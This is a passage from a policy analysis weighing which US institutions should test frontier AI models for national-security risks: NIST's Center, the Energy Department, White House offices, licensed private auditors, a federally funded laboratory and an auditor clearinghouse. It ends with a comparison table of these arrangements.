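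The bill forbids developers from releasing a model without taking part in the program, but a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it did terribly on every test. The department would report what it learned to Congress and recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include a power to block releases.

Compulsory testing would remove the Center's most obvious weakness, which is that the companies with the most to hide can decline to be tested. The department would also need much less help than the Center to test whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

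The department is a less natural choice for the bill's other subjects, which include harm to civil liberties and the labor market, because weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of either. It also lacks NIST's role in setting standards, so it would have to adopt NIST's testing methods or write its own. Writing its own would add another set of rules when the government already has too many.

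If the department collected weights from several companies, a spy who broke into its systems could steal all of them at once. The department protects nuclear weapons designs, so it may be better at guarding weights than most agencies, but testing each model on its developer's own computers would avoid the risk.

The computing threshold will also miss some dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a small model built for hacking could fall well below the threshold. A rule based on test results would be more accurate, but developers wouldn't know in advance whether it applied to them.

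### Writing the Center into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would keep the Center in NIST and give it a basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee voted on, would rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill's most important change would let the Center make voluntary agreements with developers for "classified or unclassified evaluations", whereas its present mandate lets it lead only unclassified ones. The bill would also add nuclear and radiological threats to the subjects the Center may test. Congress would still have to fund the cleared staff and secure rooms that classified tests need.

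The Center's director would have to consult the White House science office, the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the intelligence agencies. ONCD, which wanted to give the testing to ODNI, isn't on the list, though the director could add it. The agencies would have no similar duty to the Center, so the NSA, for example, wouldn't have to share any results with it.

The White House would have to include the director in any process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the science office without going through the Commerce secretary. This might have helped in June, when the Center seems to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. But the director could still be left out if a president settled a question over the phone with a few advisers instead of convening a process.

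Under the text, the director "may" release an evaluation but does not have to. That is better than leaving the choice to the White House, but the text does not protect the director from dismissal, so an official who wanted to stop a report could threaten to fire the director. The Center would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. American developers could therefore block much of a report on an unreleased model, while a Chinese developer that had published its weights could not.

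The bill gives the Center no regulatory or enforcement power. It also bars every level of government from using the information a company gives the Center to regulate that company's related activities. This should reassure developers who worry that a confidential test could lead to export controls. But if the Center tests a company's model and finds that it can hack into banks, the text doesn't make clear whether Commerce could act on that finding, since it came from the Center rather than the company. Congress should clarify this before such a case arises.

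One provision would make the system much more open by requiring the Center to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. The Center would first work on the definition with the director of national intelligence, CISA and the science office. Developers currently have nothing comparable to plan around because the NSA's threshold for hacking is secret.

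The bill authorizes up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. The Center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. The Center could pay at most 15 experts more than normal government rates, up to the vice president's salary.

The committee approved the bill 29–0. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Obernolte withdrew two amendments, one to lift the cap on experts and the other to raise the budget to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

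The unanimous vote is good evidence that both parties want to keep the Center. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate, and neither appears to have voted on it by early December.

### A separate agency within Commerce

H.R. 9363 also allows, but does not require, the Commerce secretary to study whether to move the Center to another agency in the department or make it an agency of its own. If the secretary does the study, Congress must receive the results within 30 days.

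OpenAI's June plan takes this approach, with the Center's director answering to a cabinet member instead of NIST's director. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed something similar that month in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It tells the Commerce secretary to establish the Center but doesn't place it in NIST. A summary from Trahan's office says only that the Center would be "within the Department of Commerce".

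A separate agency could have its own budget and hire without competing with NIST's other laboratories. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for three years and sets no limit on the number of highly paid experts the agency could hire. Separating the agency from NIST would also help protect NIST's reputation for neutrality.

But the testers would lose NIST's director as a buffer between them and the department's political leaders. They would also lose easy access to NIST's measurement scientists, and perhaps NIST's normal review of publications. The new agency would need its own lawyers, security office and personnel staff, which would be hard to afford if Congress provided $20 million instead of $100 million.

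Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, could make good use of the Center's expertise. But moving the Center there would confirm the suspicion that a company's test results could be used in an order to withdraw its model.

### Direct White House management

Nobody seems to have published a plan for running the tests from the White House, though the informal reporting described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) would be a step toward it. The arrangement has advantages. White House officials can settle disputes between Commerce and the NSA, see both classified and unclassified results, and reach a company's chief executive by phone, little of which the Center can do.

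The White House has no laboratory, however, so the same testers would do the work under different managers. Those managers would have to weigh a warning about a model against the president's wish to stay ahead of China, and they could soften a finding before anyone else saw it. A new president would probably replace most of them, which is bad for a program that needs comparable results over many years.

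The record on publication is also poor. Officials who won't release their testing framework would presumably be even less willing to publish results.

Under H.R. 9363, the director would send the White House a finished assessment, which is a better way to report results. If the Center found that a model had crossed a danger threshold, officials could still allow its release, but there would be a written record of the finding.

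### Private auditors with a government license

The Great American AI Act draft would give much of the checking to "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the Center would license. The rules for audits cover large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The system would work as follows:

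1. An organization applies for a license and describes the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The Center must find that the plan is adequate and that the organization is independent of the AI industry.
2. A large developer hires a licensed organization for audits twice a year and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The auditor reports to the Center on whether the developer has followed its own safety plan and whether that plan is good enough. The report must disclose any limits on access.
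4. The developer sends the Center a response with the auditor's signed opinion on whether its fixes are adequate.
5. The Center can order extra audits, revoke an auditor's license, or refer a developer to the attorney general.

The auditors would examine a company's whole system for managing risk, which the Center's tests don't cover. A model might do well on a hacking test while its developer stored the weights on a poorly protected server. The draft would also require the auditor to tell the Center within seven days if new information overturned an earlier conclusion.

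Under the draft, a developer has reduced a catastrophic risk enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $10 billion a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes easily. Many people would still object, especially if they would suffer in the disaster and get little of the benefit. Whether to accept such a risk is a political judgment, and a private auditor is an odd choice to make it.

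The draft would also change the Center's relationship with developers, because an office that licenses auditors and refers companies for prosecution is a regulator in most respects. But the draft keeps a ban, similar to the one in H.R. 9363, on using information from companies to regulate them. A developer's lawyers could argue, probably contrary to the sponsors' intent, that the ban covers the audit reports the Center would need for enforcement.

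Most of the early criticism of the draft was about its overriding of state AI laws, not about which agency should lead evaluations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups attacked the override, and one group called it "a generational mistake".

In July Obernolte, Trahan and three other members followed the draft with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). It also relies on licensed auditors, but an under secretary of commerce would license them, and audits would be annual, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because auditors could update their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. In early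 September the bill was still pending in two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

Anthropic proposed looser rules in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was too imprecise. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill in Congress.

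| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | The Center | An under secretary of commerce | Nobody |
| How the government can act | The Center refers cases to the attorney general | The Commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | A court must find an imminent catastrophic risk |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the court requirement, having lost two models for 18 days under an order that Commerce never published. But the requirement has merit, because a judge would have demanded the evidence and written reasons that were missing in June. Courts can also issue temporary orders within a day. The drawback is the high standard of proof, since testers can usually show what a model can do, but not that somebody is about to use it for a catastrophe.

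Leaving evaluators unlicensed is harder to defend. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the White House's September accord with AI companies has the same gap. It calls for outside assessments but doesn't say who is qualified to make them or what independence means. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then certify them. Desai runs an auditing company that would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is right. Even a competent auditor can mislead the public if the developer keeps the main danger out of the audit's scope.

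### A federally funded laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a research center funded by Commerce and run by an outside organization. The arrangement is based on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. The laboratory would develop evaluation methods and standards, test American and foreign AI models, and respond quickly to new security problems. The Center would oversee it and handle policy within the government.

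The main attraction of an outside laboratory is that it could pay researchers more than the government, though probably not as much as AI companies. According to the Federation, those companies often offer people who have just finished a doctorate twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An outside laboratory could also promise researchers the freedom to publish, which many company scientists lack.

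The Federation says a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per person. The Institute for Progress assumes a much higher figure, $350,000, for a technical employee at the Center. At that rate, $130 million would pay for about 370 people, with nothing left for computers.

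Setup time is a bigger problem. Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up after the government announced them. Britain's institute estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months, while Commerce was choosing an operator.

Commerce would also have to show that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. Even if the laboratory did most of the testing, the Center would need more good staff of its own so that someone inside the government could check the results it was paying for.

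The proposal's weakest point is that the laboratory would also help Commerce decide which models need export controls. Using the same scarce experts for both jobs makes sense, but after the June order, a developer would have good reason to be careful about what it showed them. Commerce could assign the jobs to different teams and bar the teams from sharing a company's confidential data.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

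Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists addresses the problem that AI developers choose their own auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign a firm to audit each company.

Suppose a model has a serious weakness and five accredited firms have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 20% chance of finding it. A developer that wants an easy audit will hire the 20% firm, and the weakness will probably go unnoticed. If the clearinghouse chose a firm at random, the chance of finding it would be 64%. Firms would also have less reason to be lenient, because pleasing a developer wouldn't win them the next audit.

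The clearinghouse would have to match firms to subjects and then choose among those qualified, because purely random assignment could send a biology audit to a firm that specializes in hacking. In a field with only two or three good firms, the choice might make little difference, so the Federation also wants the fees to help new firms enter the market.

The opt-in fee could undermine the plan. A company that expects a bad result can stay out and hire its own auditor, unless customers, insurers or the law give it a reason to join. Congress could make participation a condition of selling AI to the government, which would cover most large developers but not the whole market.

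The Federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. If Congress can no longer reliably protect such officials, courts might strike down a law protecting the Center's director. A president would find it harder to control a dozen private firms than one director, but could still pressure the clearinghouse that accredits them.

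Private audits carry their own risk of capture. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a narrow audit as a defense in court after its model causes a harm the audit didn't consider.

### Comparing the alternatives

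Some of these arrangements could work together. For instance, the Center could stay in NIST and write the methods, while accredited firms audited companies and ODNI combined the secret results. The table compares each alternative on its own, with the Center under H.R. 9363 as the baseline.

| Arrangement | Contact with developers | Running tests | Setting methods | Advising or deciding | Classified information | Ability to publish | Independence |
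|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center under H.R. 9363 | Strong, but voluntary | Limited by $20 million a year | Strong | Advice only | Allowed, if it gets cleared staff | Director may publish, but companies can withhold their data | President can still remove the director |
| Center under ODNI | Workable for US companies, poor for foreign ones | Strong on hacking, with borrowed experts for the rest | Weak, since outsiders can't check them | Quick route to the president | Excellent | Mostly summaries | Low, since its head also shapes AI policy |
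| Energy Department | Compulsory | Strong, especially on nuclear risks | Would need NIST's help | Reports to Congress, but can't fail a model | Excellent | Limited for weapons work | Ordinary cabinet department |
| Separate Commerce agency | Good, if kept away from export controls | Better, if Congress provides $100 million | Weaker without NIST's laboratories | Advice closer to the secretary | Depends on cleared staff | Depends on the law | Closer to political leaders than in NIST |
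| White House | Strong for urgent requests | No laboratory | Weak | Strongest | Excellent | Poor record so far | Lowest |
| Licensed auditors | Developers hire them | Deep access, uneven skill | Auditors propose, the Center approves | Signed opinions | Little | The Center publishes combined findings | Free of daily political control, but dependent on developers' business |
| Federally funded laboratory | Through Commerce | Strong after about 18 months | Strong, alongside the Center | Advice, including on export controls | Possible with clearances | Good in principle | Some distance from politics, but one main customer |
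| Clearinghouse and accredited auditors | Clearinghouse assigns the auditor | Depends on the firms | Sets minimum standards for auditors | Audit findings, with no power to block a model | Little | Depends on its rules | Best protection against developers choosing lenient auditors |
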